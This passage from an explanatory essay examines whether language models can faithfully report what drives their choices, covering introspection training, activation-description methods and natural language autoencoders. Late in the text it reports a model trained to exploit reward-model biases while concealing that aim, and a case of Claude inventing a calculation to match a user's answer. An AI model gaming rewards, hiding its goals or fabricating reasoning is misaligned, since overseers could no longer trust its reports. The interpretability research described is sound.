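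The long delay between choosing and reporting did not appear in every model either. In Google's Gemma 4 models, either choosing and reporting improved together or reporting stayed poor, and only the larger of the two models tested ever did both well. The Qwen3 result also depended on making the model answer at once. When the researchers let it reason first, its reports stayed comparatively faithful throughout training. That comparison comes from a single training run, but it suggests that a model that gives a poor report may still be able to give a better one. Similarly, people detected many more of the swapped photographs after an interviewer helped them recall their choice.

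### Training a model to explain itself

If a network contains information about what drives its choices, training might make that information easier to report. Plunkett and colleagues gave GPT-4o the correct weights for 50 of its 100 characters as examples of good reports, then asked about the other 50. The correlation between the weights it reported and the weights it used rose from .54 to .74. The highest correlation anyone has found in people on such tasks is about .80.

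GPT-4o could not have learned the weights of the other 50 characters from the examples, because those weights were random. So it must already have had information about them that it was not fully using in its reports. The training also helped with 100 new characters for whom the model had learned no special preferences, raising the correlation from .46 to .71. This improvement is harder to interpret, because the model chose for the new characters using its ordinary assumptions about people, and it may simply have become better at turning those assumptions into numbers.

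Another test for inside knowledge is whether a model can predict its own responses better than other models can. Binder and colleagues (2024) trained models to make these predictions, and each model was better than the others at predicting its own responses. But a model can do this by working out its response and then describing it, which doesn't require any knowledge of what caused the response. Similarly, a chess player can predict her next move by choosing it, without knowing why she prefers it.

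In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained models to describe internal states. They took a pattern of activity from Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, fed it into a trained copy of the same model as though it were a word, and asked the copy what kind of input produces it. If the pattern appears when the model reads "Tokyo", "NYC" or "Paris", a good answer is "city names". On a scale where 100 means a perfect match with the reference description, the trained copy's answers averaged 76, compared with 40 for the untrained model. A much larger Llama model averaged 74 after extra training to align its internal patterns with the smaller model's, and 64 without it.

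The trained copy needed far fewer examples than a method that looked up the most similar known pattern, so it was doing more than matching new patterns to memorised descriptions. But two models closely related to Llama-3.1-8B did as well as the copy, which suggests that the advantage comes from having similar internal patterns rather than from any special relation a system has only with itself. The researchers also found the patterns and gave them to the model, so it did not have to notice, while doing something, which of its own states was responsible.

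The copy in this experiment described a model that the researchers had left unchanged. When a model learns to explain itself, however, the training may alter its behaviour and make the explanations it is learning out of date. Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026) studied this problem in *Introspective Coupling*. They asked a model with 8 billion parameters how its answer to a question would change if they removed a hint. If the original model answers A with the hint and B without it, the training example teaches it to say that removing the hint changes its answer from A to B. But by the end of training, the model may answer B in both cases, which would make that explanation false.

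When the old explanation and the model's new behaviour disagreed, the model's explanation fitted the new behaviour 79 per cent of the time. A model that had merely memorised its training examples would have kept giving the old explanation. The figure was 82 per cent in a task about judging people's conduct and 63 per cent in one about refusing requests. This happened only when the researchers also penalised the model for drifting too far from its original behaviour. Without the penalty, its explanations fitted the original model better than the new one.

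Guo and colleagues also transferred activity from one prompt to another and measured the effects on the model's answer and on its explanation. Transfers that changed the answer more also tended to change the explanation more (a correlation of 0.89, against 0.527 for the model trained without the penalty). This is evidence of grounding, because the same internal activity affected both, but it does not show that the model knows why the hint influences it. The model may work out its answer without the hint and then say whether it differs, like the chess player who predicts her move by choosing it. Guo and colleagues do not claim that the model is aware of its own thinking.

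### Translating activity into English

Researchers at Anthropic have built a tool, called a *natural language autoencoder*, that translates a language model's internal activity into English. Šekrst and Geld explain that it uses two modified copies of the model. The first describes a pattern of activity in a few English phrases, and the second tries to reconstruct the pattern from those phrases alone. Training rewards the first copy for descriptions that allow an accurate reconstruction. The reconstructions capture roughly 60 to 80 per cent of the variation in the activity.

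Šekrst and Geld object that a description can enable the second copy to identify a pattern even if it misdescribes what the pattern does. Similarly, if a host sends you to talk to "the doctor by the window", you may find the right guest even though she is a dentist. The training includes measures to keep the descriptions in readable English, but these do not ensure that the descriptions are true.

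Besides checking reconstruction, the Anthropic researchers tested a description by editing it. While a model was writing a rhyming couplet, the description of its activity mentioned a plan to end the line with "rabbit". The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in the description, converted both versions back into activity and added the difference to the model's activity. The model then ended the line with "mouse" about half the time. This shows that the description captured activity that influences the model's choice of word.

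It is harder to confirm what kind of state a description refers to. Some descriptions attribute to a model the belief that someone is testing it. The researchers found that a state of this kind differs between tests and ordinary use, and that changing it has the expected effects. Šekrst and Geld reply that a state that only tracked how artificial a prompt looked would pass the same checks. The word "belief" comes from the copy that writes the descriptions, which learned its vocabulary from human text, just as Claude learned from such text to talk about carrying the 1.

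### Why a report may be wrong

A false report can have at least three sources, which support different conclusions about the behaviour. One is *lack of access*, where the state that drives the behaviour does not reach the parts of the network that produce the report. The best example is the Qwen3 model at step 1,000, whose reports were poor even though its choices already followed the characters' weights closely. Someone who had heard only the reports might have wrongly concluded that it chose at random or by common sense.

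Lack of access explains why a model can't accurately report how it reached an answer, but the model could still say that it doesn't know. In *invention*, it gives a plausible but false account instead, as people do when they confabulate. Claude's report that it had carried the 1 was evidence of how people usually explain addition, not of how Claude adds. The false report does not count against the addition, since the answer was right and the network had a reliable way of reaching it.

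Made-up steps in a chain of thought can be more serious, because the working is part of what the model does and may affect what it does next. When Claude made up a cosine of 0.8 to fit the user's answer, it misdescribed its reasoning and also presented an answer copied from the user as the result of a calculation. Here the mismatch shows that the answer depended on what the user wanted to hear, not on the cosine.

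A model may also give a false report because it was *trained to say something else*. To produce this deliberately, researchers gave a language model a hidden aim. The model read that reward models, the programs developers often use to score a language model's answers during training, have odd biases, such as giving higher scores to poems that end with an extra verse about the poem itself. It learned to exploit these biases, including some that nobody had trained it to exploit. The researchers also penalised it for mentioning them, so it concealed its aim when people asked.

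The Anthropic researchers found a pattern of activity in this model that represented the supposed tastes, and it was active in all 100 conversations they checked. When they suppressed this and related patterns after the model had written a poem, the probability that it would begin an extra verse fell from about 48 to about 12 per cent. So the aim helped guide the model's behaviour while the model withheld it. The penalty caused the model's silence, and inferring from that silence that the model had no such aim would have been a mistake.

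These sources call for different remedies. If a model holds the information but does not use it in its reports, better questions or training on accurate examples can help, as they did for GPT-4o. They will not help if the information never reaches the parts of the network that produce the reports, and the Qwen3 experiments suggest that the remedy may then be to change where the network stores it. Penalising false or unwelcome explanations could make matters worse, because a model that learns to leave an aim out of its chain of thought may still pursue it. Plunkett and colleagues note that many researchers consider it unsafe to train the most advanced models directly on their chains of thought, because this could teach the models to deceive.
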